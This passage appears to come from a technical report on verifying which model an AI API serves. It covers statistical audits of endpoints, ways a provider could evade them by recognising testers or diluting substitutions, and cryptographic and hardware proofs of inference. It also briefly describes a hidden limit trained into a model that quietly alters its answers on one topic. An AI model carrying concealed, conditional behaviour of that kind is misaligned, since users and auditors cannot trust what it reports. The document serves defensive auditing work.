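*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the check as a comparison of two samples. The null hypothesis is that any given answer to a test prompt is as likely to come from the API as from the reference weights. The tester collects answers from both and calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. If that probability is below a chosen level, such as 5%, the tester rejects the null hypothesis.

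To measure the difference, the test needs a way to score how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both answers have the same token. "The cat sat down" and "The dog sat down" match in three positions out of four, if each word is one token. Their measure, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), combines three averages of this score:

MMD = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2 E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

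Here *k* is the similarity score, *x* and *x*′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, *y* and *y*′ are two API answers to it, and E is the average over many pairs. Suppose two reference answers match in 20 positions on average, two API answers match in 22, and a reference answer and an API answer match in 15. The MMD is then 20 + 22 − 30 = 12. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

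To estimate how large the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) could be by chance, the tester can pool the two sets of answers, relabel them at random and recalculate the MMD, perhaps 1,000 times. If only 10 of the random relabelings give a value at least as large as the real one, a value that large would occur by chance about 1% of the time if the same model had produced both sets.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They asked each model to continue 25 short Wikipedia extracts in five languages, and collected an average of ten continuations per extract. The test's power (the probability that it detects a real difference) had a median of 77.4% across quantized and watermarked versions. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, the test still detected almost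 every swap between different models and about three-quarters of swaps within the Llama family.

The tester does not have to guess what the provider changed. After Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on 1,000 examples of computer code, the test detected the change more than half the time from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles.

### Eleven of 31 commercial endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that hosted four Llama models. They accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit versions of the weights as genuine, and flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both. Eleven endpoints failed, four of them at Perplexity, three at Amazon, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. All endpoints at Anyscale, Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed.

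Chance can't explain this result, because the researchers ran each test at the 1% level, repeated it on ten samples and failed an endpoint only if at least half of those tests rejected it. Among 31 faithful endpoints, fewer than one false alarm would be expected. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together, but others could repeat the audits, since the team published its code and most of the audits cost well under a dollar.

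An API can fail the test even if the company has not swapped the model. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, a different model altogether. But in one printed example, all three of its continuations gave a book the same publisher and year, while the reference model's varied. Genuine weights would produce that pattern at a temperature lower than the 1 the researchers had requested. At the time, only Fireworks and Together had disclosed optimizations that could affect the answers.

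A difference between two endpoints does not always mean that one gives worse answers. On a set of coding problems, the MMD between two endpoints was only moderately correlated with the gap in their accuracy.

More recent audits have found similar deviations. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), from a security laboratory at the Chinese company Tencent, describes a test that repeats a fixed question 50 times and compares the proportions of the different answers with the probabilities a trusted copy of the model gives them. Sina reports that all six outside hosts in the audit differed significantly from the model's official service on 12 such questions. The official service showed no significant difference when tested against itself. As in 2024, the test could not identify whether quantization, different settings or something else caused the differences.

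### How a dishonest provider could evade detection

The Llama audit assumed that providers were not trying to hide substitutions, but Cai and colleagues consider a provider that is. In their threat model, the user sees only the answers and any extra data the API returns. The provider can send recognizable test questions to the genuine model, serve a quantized copy that is hard to tell from the original, mix genuine and substitute answers at random, or withhold data that would help a tester. Cai and colleagues tried six ways of catching such a provider.

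A text classifier is a program trained to recognize each model's style. Earlier work reported that classifiers could tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger and smaller models in the same series with about 80%. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of four models, but these distinguished quantized copies from the originals with only about 49% to 52% accuracy, no better than chance.

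Asking the model what it is works even less well. Models often give their family name and developer, such as Gemma and Google, but a smaller or quantized member of the family gives the same answer. When Cai and colleagues asked for technical details such as the number of weights, the models answered correctly less than 5% of the time. The provider can also instruct the model to give a false identity. Instructing three other companies' models to identify themselves as Meta's LLaMA usually worked, although their answers sometimes contradicted the instruction.

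Benchmark scores can't reliably show whether an API is serving a quantized model, because quantization often changes them by less than they vary between runs. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and its quantized copy scored 77.8%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the quantized copy scored higher, at 33.2% against 29.6%. A provider that does not disclose its temperature can also blame a low score on that setting, since a high temperature makes a model less accurate. Benchmark questions are also the easiest for a provider to recognize, because they are public.

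Cai and colleagues also tested the MMD method. Its power to detect quantized copies of smaller models was usually near 5%, the rate at which it would flag an honest provider. It did better on 70B models when every answer came from a quantized copy, but its power fell to about 5% when only 20% did. Gao and colleagues reported higher median power, partly because their median also covered watermarks and heavier quantization, which are easier to detect.

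Comparing answers word for word at temperature zero does not work either, as the Thinking Machines experiment would suggest. Across 100 prompts, no API's answers ever exactly matched those from a local copy of the same model.

Token probabilities are the most sensitive evidence. If an API reports the probability the model gave to each token, a tester can compare them with the probabilities from the reference weights. Even slight quantization shifts them. They also shift a little between chips and software versions, so the tester has to allow for some mismatch. The greater weakness is that the provider decides whether to report them. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek reported the 20 most likely candidates for each token, while Anthropic and Amazon reported none.

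Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test available to users was reliable against a determined provider, and they recommended trusted hardware instead.

### When honest settings look like a substitution

Companies can serve the same weights with different default temperatures, cutoffs for unlikely tokens, repetition penalties and system prompts, often without documenting them. A test that compares their answers with those from one reference setup may flag these differences as a model substitution. The 2024 audit allowed only for differences in precision, so some of its 11 failures may have been caused by these other settings.

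*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed to distinguish a changed setting from a provider sending some requests to another model. A new setting tends to change all the answers a little, whereas sending a tenth of the requests to another model leaves most answers normal and makes a few very unusual. The test therefore adjusts for changes that affect the whole batch and then counts the unusual answers that remain.

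It runs each answer through the reference copy of the model, which assigns a probability *p* to every token in it. The surprisal of a token is −log *p*, so a token with a probability of 0.5 scores about 0.7 and one with a probability of 0.001 scores about 6.9. Some surprise is normal, because a model does not always choose its likeliest token. For each position, the test subtracts the surprisal that the model would expect on average, H, from the actual surprisal, *s*. It adds up these differences and divides by the variation expected from chance:

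*z* = Σ(*s* − H) / √Σσ²

Here σ² is the variance of the surprisal at each position. If the model wrote the answer at the assumed temperature, *z* should usually be near 0 and rarely above 3. An answer from another model often contains tokens to which the reference copy assigns very low probability, which raises *z*.

The test repeats this calculation for every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the temperature at which the scores sum closest to zero. This largely corrects for a provider lowering the temperature without disclosing it, which makes every answer more predictable. But adjusting the temperature cannot make a few answers from another model look normal without making the rest look wrong. The test then counts the answers with *z* above 3.

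To set a limit on unusual answers, Mei and colleagues generated answers from the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate setups, which varied in temperature, penalties, system prompt and precision. They set the limit high enough that the genuine model would exceed it no more than 5% of the time under any of these setups. The resulting limits were between 5 and 8 unusual answers out of 200.

### Results on 26 honest endpoints

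Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 responses from commercial APIs for two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, and for models that hosts might substitute for them. They classed 26 of the two models' endpoints as honest and ordinary, based on the hosts' documentation and a short check that each endpoint applied the temperature setting. The highest false-alarm rate among the 26 was 6.9%.

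If the pool of legitimate setups is too narrow, the test can flag an honest provider. Qwen's developer applies a penalty on its own endpoint that discourages the model from repeating words. When Mei and colleagues left such penalties out of the pool, the test wrongly flagged the developer's endpoint as serving a different model in 27% of audits with short answers.

They simulated cheating by mixing genuine answers with real API responses from other models. The table shows how often the test detected the substitution when 10% of 200 answers came from a substitute model. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and long ones at most 400.

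| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a cheaper sibling | 89% | 100% |

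The test works very well when the substitute comes from another model family, but poorly when it is the previous release of the same model. It almost never detected long answers from the developer's copy of Qwen3.6-27B, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced, apparently because those answers were not unusual for the newer model. A provider that kept an old version running on some of its servers could therefore escape detection.

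Mei and colleagues also ran the MMD test on the same pool of legitimate setups. With the threshold set high enough to flag none of them, the test never detected a 10% substitution in 200 requests. Mei and colleagues developed a competing method, and their main comparison used two answers per prompt, not ten. But a separate check on Qwen with ten answers per prompt also detected nothing, even when a quarter of the answers came from another model.

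The tester partly decides what counts as a violation. Mei and colleagues included 4-bit weights among the legitimate setups for some tests, so those tests should tolerate fairly heavy quantization. Endpoints that served 4-bit models almost always passed on short answers. A researcher who needs full-precision weights would have to define the legitimate setups more narrowly. An endpoint that openly added its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

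### How dilution hides a substitution

Substitution is much harder to detect when the provider replaces only some answers. Suppose the genuine model begins 50% of its answers with "Sure", and a substitute does so 70% of the time. The tester sees a difference of 20 percentage points if the provider replaces every answer, but only *r* × 20 points if it replaces a share *r*. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of answers, so detecting the smaller difference equally reliably takes about 1/*r*² times as many answers.

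The table shows how many answers the tester needs from both the API and the reference for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level.

| Share of answers replaced | Answers that begin with "Sure" | Answers needed from each source |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 90 |
| 25% | 55% | 1,600 |
| 10% | 52% | 9,800 |
| 1% | 50.2% | 980,000 |

If only 10% of the answers are replaced, the test needs about 100 times as many answers as it would if all of them were. The same is true of the MMD. Because the MMD is a squared distance, replacing 10% of the answers reduces it to a hundredth of its full value. But its random error shrinks in proportion to the number of answers, not the square root of that number, so 100 times as many answers is still enough.

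API-TAIL can detect a 10% substitution with a few hundred requests because it looks for individual answers that the genuine model would almost never write, not for a small shift in the average. Dilution still affects it, though. In Mei and colleagues' results for short answers, when Qwen3.8-Flash replaced 10% of the answers, the test detected it 53% of the time with 100 requests. When Qwen3.8-Flash replaced 5%, the test needed 400 requests to reach a similar detection rate (57%). Halving the share required four times as many requests, as the rule predicts, and most of the other substitutes followed the same pattern.

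*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes IRIS, a method that runs a small pilot before a full audit to predict how many requests the audit will need. IRIS then reuses the answers to estimate what share of traffic goes to another model.

Very rare changes are very hard to detect by random testing. Anthropic estimated that its hidden limit on Fable 5 would affect 0.03% of traffic. If a researcher sends 1,000 requests that resemble ordinary traffic, the chance that at least one is affected is 1 − 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰, or 26%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 10,000 requests, and the researcher would still not know which answers were affected. To detect the limit from a shift in the average, the researcher would need about 11 million times as many answers as to detect a complete substitution.

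The researcher can greatly reduce the number of answers needed by choosing prompts about the suspected topic. If half of a set of questions about training language models triggered the limit, the test would need only about four times as many answers as a test for complete substitution. A control set of unrelated programming questions would show whether any difference was specific to the topic. It is hard to know which topic to suspect if the provider has not named it.

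### Closed models and their resellers

Researchers who buy access to GPT or Claude from a reseller cannot run the model themselves, but they can use the developer's official API as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the MMD test and a method that identifies models by their style to check unofficial resellers, known as shadow APIs. One reseller's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers to mathematics and science questions that differed significantly from OpenAI's. The paper cautions that passing the test does not certify an endpoint as faithful, because the test covers only the questions asked.

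*KBF* (2026) reports an even better result using questions near the limit of a model's knowledge, where models differ in which facts they get right. Across 16 endpoints, its method detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller a meaningful amount of money, and it raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. But with only 16 comparisons, a method that wrongly flagged 17% of honest resellers would still have a 5% chance of raising no false alarms.

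A researcher checking whether the official API itself is faithful can compare its answers only with its own earlier ones. The researcher could, for example, repeat a fixed set of prompts every week and apply the MMD test to the new and old answers. But if the service was faulty when the first answers were collected, a later repair will look like a new fault.

### Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025

This could easily have happened to someone who began testing Claude at the end of August 2025, when three separate bugs were affecting Anthropic's models (Anthropic, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, 2025).

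| Cause | Effect | Main models and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Lower-quality answers | Sonnet 4, from August 5 to September 4 |
| A wrong setting on some servers | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code | Opus 4 and 4.1, August 25–28; Sonnet 4, August 25 to September 2 |
| A compiler bug sometimes discarded the most likely next token | Poor word choices | Haiku 3.5, for about ten days from late August, and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

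When the routing error began in early August, it affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. By the 1/*r*² rule, an outside tester would have needed about 400 times as many answers to notice the fault in early August as at its peak.

The real task was harder because requests were not misrouted independently. Once one message went to the wrong server, the rest of the conversation usually did too, so a researcher who sent all the test prompts in one session might have received only good answers or only bad ones. The number of separate sessions would have mattered more than the number of prompts, as with the missing TikTok accounts. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

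Other sellers of the same models could have provided a partial reference. The routing error affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% on Google's, and the other two bugs did not affect either service. At the end of August, comparing answers from Anthropic's API and Google's might have revealed a difference, and the corrupted characters would have suggested which one was wrong. Because Anthropic supplies the model to both services, the comparison would not reveal a change to the weights themselves.

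Anthropic's own tests missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so scores on long tasks hardly moved. The compiler bug also came and went depending on batch size and whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that users complained about. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected them to that day's server change. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) credits detailed user reports with helping the company find the bugs.

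Anthropic promised to test its live service continuously. The faults in Claude Code the following spring show why researchers also have to test the product people use. Anthropic says the faults did not affect its API, so repeated prompts sent there would not have revealed them. One fault, an instruction to keep answers short, had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one test only after it ran a broader set.

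### When a model name moves to another model

A change in the answers can also be deliberate and documented. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) reports that on July 31 the company replaced the preview version of "deepseek-v4-flash" with one that had gone through a new final stage of training. On September 10 it retired that model and began temporarily sending requests for the old name to its successor, V4.1 Flash, which it updated on October 17. A researcher who requested "deepseek-v4-flash" from July to November could therefore have collected answers from three or four different models.

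On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, DeepSeek reported 82.7% for the July version and 90.6% for V4.1 Flash. Anyone who missed the announcement might have credited the improvement to a better prompt.

DeepSeek also canceled a change it had announced. In its September notice, DeepSeek said that all requests for "deepseek-v4-pro" would go to V4.1 Flash from September 14 until a new Pro model was ready. After users objected, it kept V4 Pro running, as the change log now records. A researcher who read only the original notice might have thrown away valid data.

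Repeating the same prompts over time would help in both cases. V4 Flash's answers should have changed around September 10, which makes that change a good positive control, since a test that misses a documented change is unlikely to catch a hidden one. V4 Pro's answers should have been about the same before and after September 14, and a clear difference would have been a reason to ask DeepSeek what had happened.

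### Providers that recognize the tester

All of these tests assume that the provider treats the tester like any other customer. Volkswagen violated a similar assumption in emissions tests of its diesel cars. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars' software could recognize a test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The software switched on the full pollution controls only during the test, so on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving the cars on roads with portable measuring equipment.

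An AI provider could do the same more easily, because it sees every prompt before choosing which model will answer. It could defeat any audit that uses a fixed public set of questions by keeping a list of them and sending those to the genuine model. Keeping the questions secret helps only until the provider has seen them often enough to identify them. Checking token probabilities gives no protection, because the genuine model can supply those too.

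A provider can make substitution much harder to detect even if it misses some test prompts. If it normally replaces 10% of answers but recognizes nine out of ten test prompts and answers those with the real model, only 1% of the tester's answers come from the substitute, and the tester needs 100 times as many answers to detect it. If the provider recognizes the tester's account, it can answer every request with the real model, and sending more requests won't help.

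A tester can respond as the Volkswagen researchers did, by measuring under normal conditions. The tester would pay for ordinary accounts with no visible link to a research group, spread requests over time and use prompts that resemble real work. The MMD test fits this approach poorly because sending the same prompt ten times looks unusual. API-TAIL fits better because it needs only one answer per prompt, and some of its test prompts come from real conversations between users and a chatbot. But the provider may still find a pattern that the tester did not think of. According to Sina, the Tencent researchers acknowledge that no test based only on an API's answers, including their own, can fully solve this problem.

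Researchers studying an open-weight model can avoid part of the problem by auditing the answers they collected for the study. API-TAIL scores ordinary answers, so it should work on these, provided the researchers can run the reference weights and set the limit using similar prompts. A provider that recognized the researchers and sent them only the genuine model's answers would pass the audit, but the study would then be based on those answers too, so its findings would be true of the named model, though perhaps not of what other customers receive.

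## Cryptographic and hardware proof of which model ran

Black-box tests can fail when a provider recognizes the tester, and written assurances depend on the provider's honesty. A provider could instead attach evidence to each answer showing which model produced it. Without handing over the weights, it can publish a fingerprint of the model and tie each answer to that fingerprint.

### Publishing a fingerprint of the weights

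A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. SHA-256, a widely used one, turns "hello" into a code that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same code. So if a provider publishes the hash of its weights, it can't later swap in other weights that match it, and the hash reveals almost nothing about the weights. Cryptographers call such a published code a commitment.

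The provider can also build the commitment as a tree. It cuts the file into pieces, hashes each piece, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until one hash remains. A model with 400 billion weights stored at 4 bits each takes up about 200 GB, or 200,000 pieces of 1 MB. The provider can show that one piece belongs to the committed model by revealing that piece and 18 hashes, while keeping the rest secret.

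A plain hash protects short texts poorly. Anyone could guess a likely system prompt, hash it and see whether the codes match. The provider can prevent this by adding a secret random number to the text before hashing it.

Anyone can compute the hash of an open-weight model from the downloaded file, but with a closed model, outsiders can see only whether the published hash has changed. A hash alone doesn't show which model produced an answer, since a provider could publish the hash of its largest model and answer with a smaller one. Zero-knowledge proofs, trusted hardware and recomputation are three ways to check which model was used.

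### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a claim is true without revealing the secrets behind it. Here the claim is that running the committed weights on a given prompt produces a given answer.

Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose a provider multiplies table A by table B and reports the result C:

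A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), C = (19 22; 43 50)

Once the provider has fixed C, the checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 10, as a column *r*. Multiplying B by *r* gives (65, 87), and multiplying A by that result gives (239, 543). If C is right, C times *r* must also be (239, 543), and it is. If the provider had reported 23 instead of 22, the first number would have been 249. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, multiplying A by B the ordinary way takes a trillion steps, while the check takes about 300 million.

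Modern proof systems extend this idea to the whole model. The provider commits to a record of every intermediate number in the computation, and random challenges then test whether the record follows the model's arithmetic. A hash of the record generates the challenges, so the provider can't choose convenient ones. Random masks hide the weights. The checker has to trust the cryptography and the checking software, but not the provider or a chip maker.

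Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, an open-source prototype the company built with academic collaborators. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one Nvidia H100 chip proved about 110 tokens a second. The commitment to the weights took 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof of this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

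Two other systems from November 2026 make different compromises. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the calculations of models with about 30 billion weights but does not hide those calculations. About 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model, so the method suits open-weight models. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to prove answers from a closed model without changing how the provider serves it, but has produced complete proofs only for small models.

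| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick (400B) | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-0.6B |
| Proving time compared with running the model | 72–94 times | 41–50 times | About 103 times |
| Proof size | 18.8 MB | 135 MiB | 8 MiB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds | 19 seconds | 11 seconds |

The three overheads are not directly comparable because each developer measured against a different way of running the model.

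Proving all the answers customers receive would take far too much computation, but a research study needs far fewer proofs. FlashProve would need about 26 hours on one H100 to prove 10,000 requests of 1,024 tokens each. The researcher would have to store 188 GB of proofs and spend about 47 hours checking them. A more serious limit is that each request can have at most 1,024 tokens, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026), which rules out most studies of agents and long conversations.

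### What the proofs leave unchecked

By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's most likely next token after a given text. Solberg explains that an optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that the provider has cut short as a complete, shorter reply. Sable covers the whole reply, including the sampling and the point where the model stopped.

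Both systems' proofs also cover a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary rounding varies between machines. In Solberg's tests, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B ranked the same token as most likely as the standard model did at 86.3% of positions. Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests. If the provider serves the whole-number version only to researchers, the proof applies to a model that is very similar to the public one but not identical.

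Song avoids this by checking samples of the provider's real calculations and allowing for normal rounding errors. The default procedure draws 105 samples from each of three groups of calculations. If half the calculations in one group are wrong, the chance that all 105 samples miss the errors is 0.5¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that retried 2⁶⁴ times would have a chance of passing of less than about one in a trillion.

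But Song's default settings accept an answer even if just under half of the work is wrong. They would catch a provider that sends a whole request to a cheaper model, but not one that replaces 49% of the tokens in every answer. Lowering the tolerance to 10% requires 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times the resources for proving.

To save money, Song suggests proving only about 1% of answers, chosen at random after the provider has committed to all of them. If a provider replaced 10% of its answers, a customer would need about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance that at least one proof would fail. For a change as rare as the hidden limit in Fable 5, the customer would need about a million requests, a hundred times as many as if every answer were proved.

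Other methods save more time by checking only part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that checks selected paths through Llama-2-7B. Committing to the record of a calculation took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an earlier zero-knowledge system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove a calculation. But a customer who doesn't have the weights must receive those along the checked path, so each check reveals part of the model.

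### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed-off part of a computer. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the machine's operator should be unable to read or change what runs inside. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software and signs the result with a secret key that never leaves the chip. Anyone can check this signed statement, called an attestation, with the chip maker's public key.

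An attestation of the startup software does not automatically cover the weights, which are often loaded later. The software therefore has to hash the weights as they load and stop if the result differs from the public commitment. Tinfoil (2026), a small company that hosts models in enclaves, developed Modelwrap for this purpose. It lets customers check on each request that the server is using the committed weights.

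In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used enclaves to run safety tests. The provider sends an encrypted model and the auditor sends encrypted test questions, so neither sees the other's material. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed score with the hashes of the model and the test. The provider can't pick out the test questions and send them to a better model, because it never sees them.

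The paper's prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. The paper's headline figures are that running the model in the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as on an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as on a graphics chip. Its detailed prices imply that the enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the graphics chip, since 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on a graphics chip.

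Most of that overhead came from the slow processors. Some graphics chips now have their own secure mode. Song cites measurements on an H100 in which this mode reduced output by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. Trusted hardware therefore adds much less overhead than a zero-knowledge proof, but Google's TPU chips and Amazon's Trainium chips lack the same protection.

The researcher has to trust the chip maker's keys, design and internal software. Security researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves or interfere with them. Some attacks infer secrets from side effects of a calculation, such as its timing, and others tamper with memory. Physical access makes some attacks easier, and the company under study may own the machines. A researcher should therefore check that the attested version has the latest security fixes and should not accept a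 key the chip maker has withdrawn.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so people can choose which attestation to trust. But a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then expose the weights.

### Recomputing the answer

Someone who holds the model's weights can repeat the calculation and compare the results. This can be faster than generating the answer, because the checker already has the full text and can process all its tokens together instead of one by one.

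Rounding differences make an exact match too strict a test, and schemes that force identical results can be slow. Song reports that the software library for one such scheme slowed a single chip by 58% to 98%. *DiFR* (2025) instead uses a statistical test that allows for rounding.

In a simplified example, the provider and the checker agree that the random number for selecting a token is 0.7000. The model picks "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above that and "no" otherwise. The provider's machine calculates a probability of 0.7001 and picks "yes", while the checker's calculates 0.6998 and would have picked "no". Rounding could easily explain a difference of 0.0003. But if the random number had been 0.3000 and the provider had returned "no", its probability of "yes" would have to be about 0.4 lower than the checker's, which rounding can't explain.

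The checker scores every token this way and compares the total with a threshold. It sets the threshold beforehand by running the genuine model on trusted machines and measuring how much the scores normally vary.

*DiFR* detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999, according to Song. Given one genuine sample and one quantized sample, the test would therefore rank the quantized one as more suspicious over 99.9% of the time. The rates of false alarms and missed substitutions depend on the chosen threshold.

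In another version, the provider sends a compressed record of the model's internal numbers with its answer. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), this record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. That is about 8 KB for a 1,024-token answer, less than a two-thousandth of the size of a FlashProve proof. In the paper's tests, the method caught every change to the model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms, even across different types of graphics chip.

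The researcher can do the recomputation for an open-weight model, but for a closed one, someone else has to hold the weights, the hidden system prompt and the text of the conversation, and the researcher has to trust that party. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) suggests making such a checker more trustworthy by having it run simple code that people can review, using trusted hardware, or having separate teams run several servers. The UK AI Security Institute could be the checker, but every extra copy of the weights adds to the risk of theft.

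### One answer checked from start to finish

In this invented example, a researcher studies what a closed model called K tells people about voting. The company runs K in an enclave.

1. Before the study, the company publishes a configuration record in a public log that it can't secretly edit. The record contains hashes of the weights, the server software, the system prompt and the filters, along with the precision and sampling settings. Independent reviewers read the software, build it themselves and get the same hash.
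2. The researcher's program sends the enclave a new random number, 48213. The enclave returns an attestation that contains this number, the hashes of its software and weights, and a key for encrypting messages to it. The program checks the chip maker's signature and compares the hashes with the public record.
3. The program encrypts the question "Can I register to vote on election day in Maine?" with the enclave's key. Software elsewhere on the company's servers can't read or change it.
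4. K answers, "Yes, you can register in person." The enclave sends the answer with a new signed statement.
5. The researcher checks the signature and each item in the statement.

| Item in the signed statement | What the researcher does | What a mismatch could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Random number | Compares it with 48213 | The company reused an old statement |
| Hash of the configuration | Compares it with the public log | A different setup answered |
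| Hash of the question | Hashes the question as sent | Something changed the question |
| Hash of the answer | Hashes the answer as received | Something changed the answer |

If a program outside the enclave changed "Yes" to "No", the last check would fail. If the company loaded a smaller model, that model's weights would have a different hash and the enclave would not start K.

With a zero-knowledge proof, the researcher would run the checking software instead of checking a chip's signature. With recomputation, the researcher would send the question, answer and agreed random numbers to the trusted checker.

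The researcher should save the question, the answer and the statement so that another scientist can confirm which model gave the answer even after the company retires K, although nobody could then ask K a new question.

### What the statement has to cover

A statement about the weights alone would not cover most of the ways a provider can change an answer. For example, the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have the same hash despite the models' different safeguards.

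| Left out of the statement | How an alteration could escape |
|---|---|
| Weights | Approved software loads a smaller model |
| Numerical precision | The provider commits to 16-bit weights and rounds them to 4 bits after loading |
| System prompt | The software adds "Keep the answer general" before the researcher's question |
| Steering | The software changes the model's internal numbers while it answers, without changing the weights |
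| Added fine-tuning | The server leaves the committed weights alone and loads a small set of extra ones |
| Sampling rule | The provider generates five answers and returns the one it prefers |
| Input and output filters | Another program rewrites the question before the model receives it, or the answer afterward |
| Routing | The service sends questions on certain topics to another model |

How much a proof covers depends on the method. A zero-knowledge proof of the full calculation would fail if the provider used steering or extra weights, because the intermediate numbers would no longer follow from the committed model, but an attestation that hashes only the weights would still pass. To rule out steering, the attestation must also cover the software, and someone has to read that software to see what it does.

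Neither method covers a program that runs outside the proof or enclave. Song's commitment includes the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule, but external filters would need their own commitment. A provider can also manipulate sampling to some extent in Song's system by trying different values for its own random number before answering.

Every model that a request might be routed to can have a valid commitment. If a blocked question goes from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, the researcher could receive a valid proof that Opus 4.8 answered. The researcher's software must therefore check both that the proof is valid and that it is for the expected model. To learn why the request went to another model, the researcher would also need proof that the service followed its published routing rules.

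A provider could also send altered answers without a proof and blame the missing proof on a technical fault. The researcher should record every missing proof and look for patterns. If 2% of all answers lack a proof but 30% of answers about training language models do, random faults are an unlikely explanation.

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* warns that hidden changes could target a particular group, political party or person. It recommends that companies publish a "system spec" describing how the whole service behaves, and pledge not to alter answers through hidden, conditional changes. The spec would give outside reviewers a list of rules to look for in the software. Forethought considers these pledges useful but rather weak protection until outsiders can verify the service.

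### What a valid proof cannot settle

Even a complete proof covers only the answer it comes with, so a company could give researchers K with valid proofs while serving the public a cheaper model without them. Ordinary users, or researchers with ordinary accounts, could help detect this if their apps also requested proofs and compared the configuration with the public log.

The company's own staff may use a different model from the one it offers the public. Proofs from the public service don't cover servers that produce no proofs. To rule out a second model, a regulator would need to know which chips the company has and what each one is running.

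A valid proof also doesn't show that the committed model was the right one to study. If a safety tester receives an early snapshot, the proof can confirm only that the snapshot answered. Comparing the snapshot's commitment with the released model's would at least reveal that the weights had changed. The same comparison would have exposed the Llama 4 mismatch on LMArena without relying on anyone to notice the difference in emoji use.

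The commitment doesn't show how the company trained the model. For example, the limit that Anthropic trained into Fable 5.2 is part of the weights, so the model would pass every check. A company could also commit to weights that are mostly zeros. Song describes work on such "hollow" models, which have the structure of a large model but need far less computation. The proof would still be valid because the company committed to the hollow model.

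### What developers offered in late 2026

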